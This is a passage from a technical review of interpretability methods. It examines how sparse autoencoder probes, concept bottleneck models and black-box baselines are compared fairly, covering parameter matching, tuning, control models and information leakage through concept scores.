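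For the SAEs, they used the k-best readout with 16 or 128 latents, from dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents. They compared this with five methods on the raw activations: logistic regression (a linear probe), logistic regression on the directions in which the activations vary most, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each method, they chose from ten settings.

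The comparison imitates someone who has several methods available and must pick one without seeing the test set. For each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the baseline with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its test AUC. They then added the SAE probes to the collection and picked again. The value of SAEs for that dataset is

gain = test AUC of the pick with SAEs available − test AUC of the pick without them

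Adding SAE probes to a collection of baseline probes and letting validation data choose among them is a fairer test of added value than counting head-to-head wins. Someone who tries many SAEs and reports the best test score benefits from luck. If ten equally good probes have test AUCs with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best will on average be about 0.015 above their mean. Adding a probe to a collection also can't lower the collection's best test score, so a useless addition never appears to do harm. When validation data decide the choice, a probe that won by luck tends to do worse on the test set, and the gain from adding SAE probes can be negative. Choosing on validation data can also help the SAE, because a method that loses on most datasets is still worth having if validation data reveal the few on which it wins.

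With up to 1,024 training examples, the rule picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected little in such easy conditions. They thought that latents resembling real concepts would help most where the labels gave less guidance, so they tried harder settings:

- Scarce data: they varied the training set from 2 to 1,024 examples.
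- Class imbalance: they varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- Label noise: they flipped up to half of the training labels.
- Covariate shift: on eight datasets, they tested the probes on altered texts, for example in another language.

SAEs brought no meaningful average gain with scarce data or imbalanced classes. The rule did select them for up to 40 datasets, but with very few examples most methods had perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke ties in favour of the SAE. Under label noise and covariate shift, validation data no longer resemble the test data, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did worse on average in both settings. One latent shows why, as it detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, but its AUC dropped to 0.64 on French texts. The researchers repeated every setting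 except covariate shift with a second language model, Llama-3.1-8B, and got similar results.

Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that they used test scores from the standard setting to choose k and the SAEs. That leak would normally inflate the SAE probes' scores, so it does not weaken a negative result. Adding several SAE probes to the collection at once may have biased the test against SAEs, because it gave those probes more chances to be selected for a lucky validation score. However, logistic regression also had a higher average test AUC when the methods were compared directly.

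They conclude that SAEs gave no consistent advantage over ordinary methods, and that researchers should put as much effort into the baselines as into the SAE. They present this result as one piece of evidence about how useful SAEs are rather than a case against SAEs altogether.

### Results in favour of sparse autoencoders

Some of the disagreement with more positive studies comes from how they handle long texts. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly beat ordinary ones when they used each latent's highest value across all the tokens of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on a random sample of 60 datasets, and the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2%, using only the last token, to 19.6%. When they also gave the baseline access to all the tokens, through a probe that learns how much weight to give each one, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. These percentages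 do not match whole numbers of wins out of 60, but they do match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the drop caused by the stronger baseline amounts to about five datasets.

In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) found that SAE probes that took the highest value of each feature over tokens beat probes on raw GPT-4o activations. The tasks were detecting harassment and violence, detecting wrong answers to factual questions, and classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The raw probes used either the last token or the highest value of each activation over tokens, and Kantamneni and colleagues had found the latter to be a poor baseline. It is therefore unclear whether the SAE probes would also have beaten a raw probe that learns to weight the tokens.

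The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) concludes that the positive and negative findings do not necessarily contradict each other, because the studies differ in their activations, selected latents, classifiers, baselines and methods of combining tokens.

*Position* accepts that SAEs may be worse at predicting a concept someone has already labelled, and argues that their strength is finding concepts nobody thought to label. Kantamneni and colleagues came across an example in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One latent's predictions seemed to conflict with the labels, and many of the sentences where they conflicted turned out to be mislabelled. A majority vote of three language models rejected 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent matched the corrected labels far more often than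 logistic regression did. But overall accuracy on the corrected labels was about equal, so the latent must have done worse on the sentences that were labelled correctly. The researchers could also find the bad labels with logistic regression once they looked for them, so the example supports SAEs as a convenient tool for discovery, but not the only one.

### Pitfalls

A dense readout can undo the sparsity that made the SAE readable. In Tillman and Mossing's SAE, 64 latents are active on each token, so a passage of 100 tokens could have up to 6,400 nonzero latents once they take the highest values. They kept about 1,000 of the best, which is still far more than anyone will read. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) includes a more extreme case. Skipping the SAE's activation function, the step that sets most latents to zero, raised the ImageNet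 accuracy of the sparsest SAEs. Without that step, the latents are just Ea + e, and the classifier computes

w·(Ea + e) + v = (Eᵀw)·a + (w·e + v)

The accuracy of a linear probe on the activations measures how well the original features predict the label, so it shows nothing about the sparse latents. Reporting accuracy for probes that use only k latents, at several values of k such as 1, 20 and 100, shows how much accuracy remains when there are few enough inputs for a person to read.

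Choosing latents with the test labels inflates the score, and large dictionaries make this worse. If 16,384 latents were each active on a random half of 100 test examples, independently of one another and of the labels, a typical latent would match about 50 labels, but the best would match about 70 by chance. Real latents overlap and many are rarely active, so the inflation will differ, but the latents should still be chosen using only the training data. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* selects them afresh within each training fold when tuning the classifier, refits the classifier on the whole training set and only then uses the test set. The SAE and k should also be fixed before anyone looks at the test scores.

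The SAE and the linear probe both use activations from a pretrained model, but an SAE trained on a much larger corpus has also learned from unlabelled text that the probe has not. Tillman and Mossing's SAE was trained on about 144 billion tokens, while their labelled moderation set had 2,610 passages. If the SAE predicts better, the extra text may be the reason rather than the sparsity. A simpler unsupervised method, such as principal component analysis, can be fitted to the same outside activations and given the same classifier to check this. Another option is to train the SAE only on the task's own training examples, separately for each split. This removes the extra data, but a few hundred bird photographs may be too few to learn a good dictionary.

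## Matching capacity, training effort and supervision

A black box, a CBM and an SAE with a readout differ in design, but also in size, training time and training labels, and researchers may try more settings for one than for another. Any of these differences can produce a gap in accuracy, so before attributing a gap to readable concepts, researchers try to match the models in as many other respects as possible.

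The backbone, the network that supplies the activations, is the easiest thing to match. *AnyBottle*, for example, trains its black-box teacher and its bottleneck on the same frozen backbone. The choice of backbone can greatly affect accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues built several CBMs from one template and fitted a linear classifier to the concept scores of each. The classifier identified 72% of the birds with a ResNet50 backbone, but only 43% with a BagNet, which sees only small patches of a photograph. Saralajew and colleagues warn that swapping the backbone may change more than the patch size, so patch size may not explain the whole difference.

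No design can match a CBM and a black box on everything. A CBM's concept layer is as wide as its concept list, so a CBM and a black box with the same number of parameters usually have different shapes. An ordinary black box doesn't learn from concept annotations, so giving it the same supervision as a CBM would make it a different kind of model. A CBM also has the setting λ, which has no equivalent in a black box. Researchers have to decide which factors matter for their question, match those, and train extra models to measure the effect of the others.

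### Counting parameters

The globe simulation of Parisini and colleagues, in which models use 64 activations to predict whether a buried treasure is within range, is small enough to count by hand. The paper doesn't give parameter counts, but they follow from its layer sizes:

black box: 64 × 128 + 128 + 128 + 1 = 8,449

SAE: 64 × 60 + 60 + 60 × 64 = 7,740

CBM: 64 × 2 + 2 + 1 = 131

The black box has 128 hidden units, each with 64 weights and an offset, and its output adds 128 weights and one more offset. The SAE has 60 latents, each with 64 encoder weights, an offset and a dictionary vector of 64 numbers. The CBM has 64 weights for each of its two concepts and three parameters in its head, so the black box has about 64 times as many parameters as the CBM. For gulls and terns, with 512 activations, the black box has 65,793 parameters, the SAE 307,500 and the three-concept CBM 1,540, counted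 the same way.

The SAE's total parameter count overstates its capacity to predict labels. The decoder isn't used to compute the latents, so a linear readout on all 60 latents of the globe SAE would use 3,900 encoder parameters and 61 of its own, and only those 61 would be trained on the labels.

Counting frozen parameters can also make two models look more closely matched than they are. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (Opsahl and Antun, 2024) compares a standard network with a CBM on the CUB bird photographs. The standard network has 11,425,032 parameters and the CBM has 11,371,880, a difference of 0.5%. But both totals include a shared frozen backbone of 11,176,512 parameters. The standard network has 248,520 trainable parameters and the CBM has 195,368, which is 21% fewer. Researchers who want to show that two models match should therefore count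 only trainable parameters.

### Two linear steps make one

The shape of a model can matter more than its size. The CBM of Parisini and colleagues applies a linear concept map and then a linear head, and these two steps combine into one:

ŷ = σ(u·(Qa) + t) = σ((Qᵀu)·a + t)

Qᵀu is a single list of 64 weights, so the CBM is a linear classifier on the activations, just like a linear probe. Its 131 parameters describe a boundary that 65 numbers could describe. Conversely, any linear probe can be written as a CBM of this form by setting one row of Q to the probe's weights. On a yes-or-no task, passing the prediction through two scores therefore doesn't limit which linear boundaries the CBM can draw. Only the concept loss constrains the CBM, by pulling the scores towards the annotations.

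The black box has a hidden layer with ReLU, so its decision boundary can bend, while the CBM's is straight. Its lead over the CBM therefore reflects both the CBM's use of concepts and its straight boundary. Suppose the black box gets 90%, a linear probe 85% and the CBM 84%. Five of the six points then come from the straight boundary and only one from the use of concepts. Without the linear probe, a reader would attribute all six to the concepts.

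When there are more classes than concepts, the bottleneck restricts a linear model. The combined weights form a matrix with one row per class, and the number of independent rows can't exceed the number of concepts. With 112 concepts for 200 bird species, the CBM can use at most 112 independent directions, while a linear probe can use up to 200 if it has at least 200 activations as input.

Whether a linear boundary lowers accuracy depends on the task. In the 600 synthetic datasets of Parisini and colleagues, the concepts and the noise follow normal distributions, and both the task score and the activations are weighted sums of them. The best prediction of the task score from the activations is then also a weighted sum, so no classifier can beat the best linear one. The black box's hidden layer therefore gives it no real advantage, so its lead over the CBM with independent concepts must come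 from the concept list, the concept loss or the training. A nonlinear boundary might help on the gull-and-tern and sarcasm tasks, but Parisini and colleagues don't report a linear probe that would show whether it does.

Many studies compare models with different architectures. For example, *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) compares a black-box network that has one hidden layer with a concept bottleneck model that has a linear task head.

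### Two ways to match the parameter count

One way to give the globe CBM as many parameters as the black box is to add concepts. With k concepts, the CBM has 64k + k + 1 parameters, so 130 concepts give 8,451, two more than the black box. But 130 scores computed from 64 activations can preserve everything in the activations, so the concept layer is no longer a bottleneck. The model is also still a linear classifier. The activations depend on only three concepts, so the researcher would have to invent most of the other concept names.

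A better way is to put a hidden layer before the two concepts:

g = ReLU(Va + b)

ĉ = Qg

ŷ = σ(u·ĉ + t)

With m hidden units, this model has 64m + m + 2m + 2 + 1 = 67m + 3 parameters, so 126 units give 8,445, four fewer than the black box. The prediction still passes through two scores, but combining the last two steps as before gives ŷ = σ((Qᵀu)·g + t), which is the formula of a black box with 126 hidden units. The two models can therefore compute almost the same functions, and the main remaining difference is the concept loss.

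Parisini and colleagues compare each row of Q with the SAE's dictionary vectors, which works because both are directions in activation space. With a hidden layer, each row of Q has 126 entries that refer to hidden units, so this comparison no longer works. The researchers could use the gradient of each concept score instead, but it changes from one input to the next. The hidden layer's added flexibility also gives joint training more room to store label information in the concept scores, so the study should report concept error alongside accuracy.

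Shrinking the black box is a poor alternative because the smaller network no longer shows how well a capable network can do the task. A black box with two hidden units, for example, has 133 parameters and nearly matches the original CBM.

Matching a baseline's size doesn't guarantee that it is strong. *ShifaMind* (2026) compares a model that assigns diagnostic codes to clinical notes with a "capacity-matched" CBM that has the same backbone, data split and training schedule. The new model has a macro-F1 of 0.712 and the CBM 0.164. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and macro-F1 averages this over the codes. The new model multiplies a text representation by a gate, so the comparison tests a different form of bottleneck. The CBM's score is also so low that its settings may not have suited it. Testing a plain black box and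 a CBM of the same size without the concept loss would help to show whether they did.

### A ladder of control models

Researchers can use control models to measure the effects of differences that remain after matching. Each control differs from another model in one respect, so researchers can go from the linear probe to the concept bottleneck model by changing one thing at a time.

| Models to compare | What differs |
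|---|---|
| Linear probe and black box | The hidden layer |
| Black box and the same network with a narrow, unnamed layer | The width of the layer before the output |
| Black box and a black box that also predicts the concepts | The concept annotations |
| Narrow network without a concept loss and CBM | The concept loss, including the annotations it uses |
| Black box that also predicts the concepts and CBM | Whether the label has to pass through the concept scores |

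Setting λ to zero in the CBM produces the narrow network without a concept loss. The concept layer keeps its width, but its units no longer have assigned meanings. In the linear CBM of Parisini and colleagues, this control can learn the same decision boundaries as a linear probe. Comparing their accuracies is therefore an easy way to check the training, because a clear difference means that at least one of them has not trained properly.

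The black box that also predicts the concepts is a multitask model. It computes both outputs from the same hidden layer:

ŷ = σ(w·h + v)

ĉ = Kh

A black-box network trained to predict both concepts and labels learns from the same concept annotations as the CBM and can use the same joint loss, but its label prediction doesn't depend on the predicted concepts ĉ. If it does better than the CBM, the concept annotations can't be the reason.

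Koh and colleagues included most of these controls in 2020. Their two tasks were identifying the 200 bird species and grading knee X-rays for arthritis. In the knee task, the models predict a severity grade from 0 to 3, and the concepts are ten clinical signs such as bone spurs and narrowed joints. The knee errors in the table are root mean square errors, measured in grades.

| Model | Learns from concept annotations | Bird error | Knee error |
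|---|---|---|---|
| Black box without a narrow layer | No | 17.3% | 0.443 |
| Narrow layer, no concept loss | No | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Multitask black box | Yes | 16.2% | 0.425 |
| Joint CBM | Yes | 19.9% | 0.418 |

For birds, the narrow layer changed the error by only 0.2 points, less than the variation between random seeds. The concept annotations lowered the error by 1.1 points. Making the label prediction pass through the concepts then raised it by 3.7 points, from 16.2% to 19.9%. The usual comparison, between the CBM and the narrow standard model, shows a gap of only 2.4 points because the improvement from the annotations offsets part of the error added by the bottleneck.

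For knees, the CBM had a lower error than the standard model, 0.418 against 0.441. The multitask model, which uses concept annotations without a bottleneck, reached 0.425, so the annotations alone can account for about 70% of the improvement. The remaining 0.007 is smaller than the variation in the multitask model's results.

Koh and colleagues also used the annotations after training the standard model, by fitting linear probes to predict the concepts from its hidden layer. These probes got 9.3% of the bird concepts wrong, compared with 3.1% for the joint CBM. A black box probed after training is therefore a weaker control than a multitask model, because the annotations can't influence the features the black box learns.

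Recent studies use similar controls. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) builds its black box by setting the concept loss to zero in a hybrid CBM, which has 500 extra units alongside its concepts. The black box therefore matches other hybrids in width, but an ordinary CBM without the extra units would still be narrower. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the standard model and the CBM use the same encoder and task head designs, and the CBM adds only the concept predictions.

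*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that a CBM trained on both the task and concept losses consistently did better than one trained on the task loss alone, and suggests that concept labels carry richer information than class labels. That explanation agrees with the multitask result of Koh and colleagues, but this comparison can't confirm it, because adding the concept loss changes both the information the model receives and the meaning of its concept layer.

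Saralajew and colleagues isolated the effect of the task loss by training two CBMs with the same BagNet backbone, one on concepts only and the other on concepts and labels together. They then fitted a linear classifier to each model's scores. Adding the task loss raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. Reporting only species accuracy would have hidden that drop.

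### The same images or the same labels

No control fully solves the problem of matching supervision, because researchers have to decide what counts as an equal amount. For the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues found that a sequential CBM trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as the standard model trained on all of it. The standard model learns from 21,340 X-rays with one grade each. A quarter of that is 5,335 X-rays, but each has ten concept labels as well as a grade, so the CBM learns from 58,685 labels, nearly three times as many as the standard model.

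Which count matters depends on cost. The CBM is cheaper if new X-rays are expensive and a radiologist can note the clinical signs while grading, but the standard model is cheaper if a hospital already has thousands of graded X-rays without concept labels. The bird annotations are a special case because all birds of a species share them, so they add no information about the individual photograph once the species is known. The 1.1 points that the multitask model gained must come from information in the annotations about similarities between species, or from the effect of the extra loss on training.

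Researchers can at least report the difference in supervision. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) includes a column in its results table for the annotations of individual images each method uses in training. Readers can then see whether a more accurate model was also trained with more annotation.

### Equal epochs and full training

An epoch is one pass through the training data. Giving each model the same number of epochs favours models that learn quickly, and the same number of epochs can mean very different amounts of training on datasets of different sizes. Parisini and colleagues trained the CBMs for both of their real tasks for 30 epochs, with 512 examples in each update. The sarcasm task had about 50 updates per epoch and 1,500 in total. For gulls and terns, each training set has about 798 photographs, so there were only two updates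 per epoch and 60 in total.

Sixty updates may be too few to train the gull and tern CBM. The researchers used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001, so each update usually changes a weight by about 0.001 or less, and most weights can move by no more than about 0.06 over 60 updates. The accuracy of 0.755 with three concepts might rise with longer training. A plot of the validation loss would show whether it was still falling when training stopped.

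The models in these two tasks also trained for different numbers of epochs. In one task, the black box trained for 60 epochs and the CBMs for 30. In the globe task, the black box and the CBMs trained for 30 and the SAE for 60 because, as Parisini and colleagues explain, learning features without labels usually takes longer. Different training lengths are fine if every model has stopped improving, but the paper doesn't show that they had.

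The alternative is to train each model until it stops improving on validation data. For the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues trained every model for 30 epochs and kept the weights from the epoch with the lowest validation error in predicting the grade. They retrained the bird models to convergence. Saralajew and colleagues also trained their linear classifiers to convergence when testing whether CBM predictions can be reconstructed from the concept scores, so that stopping early couldn't explain a poor reconstruction.

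Researchers also have to choose which measure decides when to stop training. Saralajew and colleagues used concept accuracy for their CBMs, whereas Koh and colleagues used task error on the knee X-ray task. A CBM stopped at its best concept accuracy may not have reached its best task accuracy, which would put it at a disadvantage against a black box that has only the task to learn. Reporting the measure lets readers judge how much this might matter.

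### Equal tuning

Most models do better when researchers try several learning rates and other settings. A new model tuned over 48 trials will often beat a baseline tuned over six, even if the two methods are equally good. Part of the advantage is luck on the validation data, as with the choice among many SAE probes, but the longer search is also more likely to find good settings.

The concept weight λ makes equal tuning harder. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that its results depend heavily on λ. *ConceptM3oE* (2026), which tests concept models for classifying tissue samples, found that setting the concept weight too high lowered macro-F1 to 73.48%, compared with 77.32% for its best model with a single layer of concepts. If a CBM tries four values of λ with every combination of the settings it shares with the black box, it gets four times as many trials as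 the black box.

Opsahl and Antun gave the standard model and the CBM the same number of tuning trials, even though the two had different settings to tune. In their experiments with synthetic images of shapes, they tried four learning rates and three dropout rates for every model. For the standard model, they also tried four ways of lowering the learning rate over time. For the CBM, they kept that setting fixed and tried four ways of weighting the concepts instead. Each model therefore had 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 trials. On the bird photographs, each had six.

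Equal numbers of trials don't guarantee equally good results, however. In the bird experiment, every concept-based model got at least 15 of the 112 concepts wrong on about half of the test images. Opsahl and Antun attribute this to unclear annotations. But Koh and colleagues, who used similar labels and fine-tuned the whole image network, got only 3.1% to 3.4% of the concepts wrong on average, or about four per image. So the frozen backbone or the small search may also be responsible.

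The goal of the search matters as well as its length. Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the highest task accuracy while concept accuracy stayed high. Selecting for task accuracy alone would tend to favor a smaller λ and produce a model closer to a black box. Researchers should therefore fix the rule for choosing λ before they see the results.

Tuning every baseline takes time, so some researchers reuse settings from an earlier study, as *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* does. That is reasonable when the data and backbone are the same, but the old settings may suit some models better than others. Copying old accuracies is riskier because results for the same type of model can differ between studies. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives accuracies on CUB of 69.87% for a sequential CBM and 70.38% for an independent one, while Koh and colleagues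 had reported errors equivalent to 75.7% and 76.0%. These differences of almost six points are more than twice the 2.4-point gap that Koh and colleagues found between the joint CBM and the standard model. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* also reruns another baseline on the official CUB split, because the random split in the original study could have let test images influence the choice of model.

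### Did larger inputs lower the CBM's accuracy?

In the synthetic data of Parisini and colleagues, the CBM was less accurate in both correlated conditions than in the independent one, although its accuracy ceiling should typically have risen. Training effort may explain the drop. The CBM's squared error on the concepts was about 20 times as large with reinforcing concepts as with independent ones, and about 30 times as large with opposing concepts.

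A well-fitted concept map would show no such rise. The 64 activations are a random linear mixture of the 50 concepts, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Ordinary least squares can undo this mixture with an average squared error of

0.3² / (64 − 50 − 1) = 0.007

per concept. Correlations between the concepts don't appear in this formula, so the error should be about the same in all three conditions. Even the CBM's error of 2.1 with independent concepts is about 300 times larger. If the paper's figure adds up the errors of all known concepts, of which there are 25 on average, it is still about 12 times larger. The CBMs had therefore not learned the best concept map in any condition, and were furthest from it when the concepts were correlated.

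One possible reason is the size of the inputs. When Parisini and colleagues make the unknown concepts correlate with the known ones, they also increase the variance of the unknown concepts by

CᵀB⁻¹C

where B is the covariance matrix of the known concepts and C holds their covariances with the unknown ones. This keeps the full covariance matrix valid and leaves the known concepts unchanged. But the activations mix all 50 concepts, so they become more variable too.

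The increase is also larger for opposing concepts than for reinforcing ones. For example, two known concepts might each have variance 1, with a covariance of 0.5 between them. If an unknown concept has a covariance of 0.5 with both (the reinforcing condition), its variance rises by 0.33. If its covariances are 0.5 and −0.5 (the opposing condition), its variance rises by 1. The design therefore enlarges the inputs most in the condition where it creates frustration.

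The paper's results fit this pattern. Its term T₃ measures the added variance, weighted by how much each unknown concept matters to the task. Compared with the independent condition, T₃ typically rose by 639 with reinforcing concepts and by 2,060 with opposing ones. The concept error typically rose by 5.75 and 20.2. Both increases are therefore between three and four times as large with opposing concepts. (These typical values are estimates of the median change. The averages are much larger because of a few extreme datasets.)

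Larger inputs can raise the concept error even if training otherwise goes equally well. If the learned weights for a concept differ from the best ones by a vector δ, the extra squared error is δᵀΣδ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Multiplying Σ by ten therefore multiplies the error from the same δ by ten. Adam changes each weight by at most roughly 0.001 per update, however large the inputs are. If the CBMs trained for 30 epochs, as on the globe, they had only about 360 updates to correct their weights.

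The same λ also balances the two losses differently in each condition. With λ fixed at 1, the concept error of 2.1 in the independent condition is three times the task loss of a model that guesses the label, and the error of 63.7 with opposing concepts is about 90 times that loss. Training then mostly reduces the concept error rather than the task loss.

The main evidence against this explanation is that the black box had the same inputs and its accuracy held steady. But the black box doesn't have to recover the known concepts, and in most of the datasets it can use the enlarged unknown concepts because they help determine the label. The CBM has to cancel out the unknown concepts to predict the known ones. A fairer check would use only the datasets in which the label doesn't depend on unknown concepts, since both models would then have to cancel them out.

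Parisini and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to frustration and don't test the effect of input size, so the explanation given here is a hypothesis. Three experiments could test it:

- Multiply all the activations in the independent condition by a constant. This scales the signal and the noise equally, so the concepts are as easy to recover as before. If the CBM's accuracy falls, large inputs are enough to cause the problem.
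- Rescale the activations, using the training data, so that they vary equally in every direction. If input size is responsible, the three conditions should become much more alike.
- Fit the concept map by least squares and then fit the head to its scores by logistic regression, run to convergence. This removes the learning rate and the number of epochs from the concept map. If the CBM still does worse with opposing concepts than its ceiling allows, training can't be the whole explanation and frustration becomes a more likely cause.

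## Information that leaks past the named concepts

Poor training can make a CBM less accurate than its known concepts allow, but a CBM can also exceed that limit if its concept scores contain information that the concept names don't cover. Researchers call this leakage. It can make a CBM as accurate as a black box while making its explanations misleading.

### How continuous scores carry extra information

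Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain leakage with two concepts, fur and tail, that can't separate cats from dogs. Suppose a CBM gives cats 0.95 for fur and 0.93 for tail, and gives dogs the reverse (the numbers are invented). Every score rounds to a correct "yes", but the task head can tell the animals apart by comparing the two scores. Someone reading the explanation learns only that the animal has fur and a tail. If that person sets fur to 1, the comparison no longer separates cats from dogs, so a correct intervention can make the answer worse.

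Joint training encourages such patterns because anything in the scores that helps predict the label lowers the task loss. Training the concept map first, without the labels, doesn't solve the problem, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their task was to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no" and both should have been useless. A sequential CBM still reached 69% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

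A concept score depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". Two digits may score 0.001 and 0.004 for "is a four", and the difference reflects their positions along one direction in the data. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes this as a projection that preserves some of the data's structure. In the digit task, the scores for "is a four" had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction in which the images varied most. Position along that direction alone was enough to tell odd from even with 86% accuracy.

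Joint training can leak much more information through the concept scores. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label is "yes" if at least two of three random numbers are positive. The concepts are whether each number is positive, but the CBM learns only the first two. These two concepts agree half the time, and then they determine the label. Otherwise the label depends on the third number, and a guess is right half the time, so the best possible accuracy from the two concepts is 50% + 25% = 75%. (Mahinpei and colleagues give a maximum of about 83%, but the network they trained on the true concepts reached 75%.) The joint CBM exceeded 90% accuracy for every concept weight λ of 0.1 or less. Either of its scores alone predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 would mean no information.

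The amount of leakage also depends on technical choices unrelated to the concepts. In a third task, a classifier given the true concepts had 74.5% accuracy and a network given the original features had 99.3%. A sequential CBM reached 95.9% with linear concept scores, but 89.5% when a sigmoid limited the scores to between 0 and 1. Researchers who compare CBMs should therefore use the same type of score in each.

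### Wide concept layers

A wide concept layer can pass on nearly everything in the activations even if nobody has trained it. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved this for a linear layer W filled with random numbers. If there are k concepts and r activations, a head with weights m computes

m·(Wa) = (Wᵀm)·a

This equals a linear probe with weights w whenever Wᵀm = w, which is a set of r equations with k unknowns. With at least as many concepts as activations, random weights almost always allow a solution, so the head can copy any linear probe exactly. With fewer concepts, the head can only copy the part of w that lies within k random directions. On average, that part has k/r of the squared length of w, and the rest is lost:

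average squared error ≤ largest variance × (1 − k/r) × ‖w‖²

Three random concepts preserve 0.6% of the squared length of a vector of 512 activations, 256 preserve half, and 512 preserve all of it. Many image networks end in a linear layer, so an untrained concept layer with as many concepts as activations can recover the black box's full accuracy.

The gull and tern CBM has only three concepts, which is too few for this kind of leakage. But a narrow layer can still leak under joint training, because a single row of the concept map is enough to copy a linear probe on a yes-or-no task.

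Yan, Wang and colleagues had already found the effect with words in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023). They scored each CUB photograph by how well its CLIP activations matched a list of phrases, then fitted a linear classifier to the scores. The phrases were either bird attributes written by the language model GPT-3 or strings of one to five random English words. With 512 phrases, the classifier was as accurate using random words as using the attributes. Random-word accuracy dropped little with 256 phrases but fell sharply with 64.

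Yan and colleagues suggest that random phrases point in nearly perpendicular directions, so a long enough list of them preserves the whole image vector. They also tried phrases with similar directions, such as "red wings" and "yellow wings". These did worse than random phrases in long lists but better in short ones, so the meaning of the phrases mattered mainly when the list was short.

### Binary concepts

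The most direct remedy for leakage is to round each concept score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the head. Researchers call the rounded scores hard concepts and continuous scores soft concepts. In the hard CBMs that Havasi and colleagues describe, the head is trained on the true concept annotations, so the concept map can't learn to encode extra information for the head to use.

This remedy costs accuracy. If the list lacks a concept that the task needs, the head can no longer get that information from the other scores. A hard CBM that predicts each concept separately also can't represent the fact that some go together or exclude each other, as fur and scales do. Havasi and colleagues address this by predicting the concepts one after another, each from the image and the concepts already predicted. For missing concepts, they add a few unnamed binary units, which make part of the prediction unexplained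 again. They measure how much with a version of completeness based on information instead of accuracy:

completeness = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

where I is mutual information (the amount that one quantity reveals about another), c stands for the named concepts, x for the image and y for the label.

Hard concepts don't stop leakage entirely either. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random planes through a set of images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, and defined each concept as lying on one side of a plane. The table shows how accurately a network could tell odd digits from even ones using these meaningless concepts. A similar network given the pixels reached 99% accuracy.

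| Random concepts | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Rounding each concept score to yes or no removes the information in its extra digits, but the combination of answers still carries information. A hundred such answers identify an image fairly well, whatever the questions are.

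*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that leakage is not always worth removing, since real concept lists are rarely complete. With only 22 concepts for the 200 CUB species, an independent CBM had 47.61% accuracy. A hybrid CBM with 500 extra unnamed units reached 73.31% and predicted the concepts almost as well as the independent one. Its training also included the task loss computed with the true concept values in place of the predicted ones, which kept the model responsive to corrections.

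The paper calls such leakage benign, meaning that the extra information stays separate from the part of the model that a person corrects. As evidence, it compares the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, close to the 4.45 for two independent CBMs trained with different seeds. Without the added loss, the average was 2.01.

This is a good reason to use such a model, but it doesn't make the comparison with a black box fair. The hybrid's 25.7-point gain can't be credited to the 22 named concepts. The overlap in the largest weights also doesn't measure the combined effect of the 500 unnamed units, which could be large even if each weight is small.

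### Measuring leakage directly

Where true concept labels exist, researchers can try to measure leakage itself. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the uncertainty about the label, so leakage is how much the soft scores ĉ reduce that uncertainty for someone who already knows the hard concepts c.

A low leakage score doesn't guarantee that the concepts explain the prediction. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the label than their true values do. In a test with one seed, an ordinary CBM scored 0.052 and a design called ECBM scored 0.002. ECBM's low score is misleading because its label prediction uses the image directly and bypasses the concepts.

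Leakage can also vary with the dataset. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) reports that VLG-CBM, the model of Srivastava and colleagues, was the only method to largely avoid leakage on one dataset, but its leakage score was 92% on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Researchers should therefore measure leakage on the task they are studying.

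### Counting the concepts behind a prediction

Many recent CBMs get their concepts from language models and have no true labels to measure leakage against. Srivastava and colleagues propose limiting how many concepts each class can use, so that the head can't combine hundreds of scores to rebuild the activations. Their measure is the number of effective concepts (NEC):

NEC = (total number of nonzero weights in the head) / (number of classes)

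To compare two CBMs, they adjust the sparsity penalty until both have the same NEC, often 5, and then compare accuracies.

Showing only the top five concepts of a dense model is no substitute for training a sparse one. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each species, 49% of one earlier CBM's predictions on CUB changed, as did 81% of another's. For VLG-CBM, which was trained with an NEC of 5, 0.12% changed.

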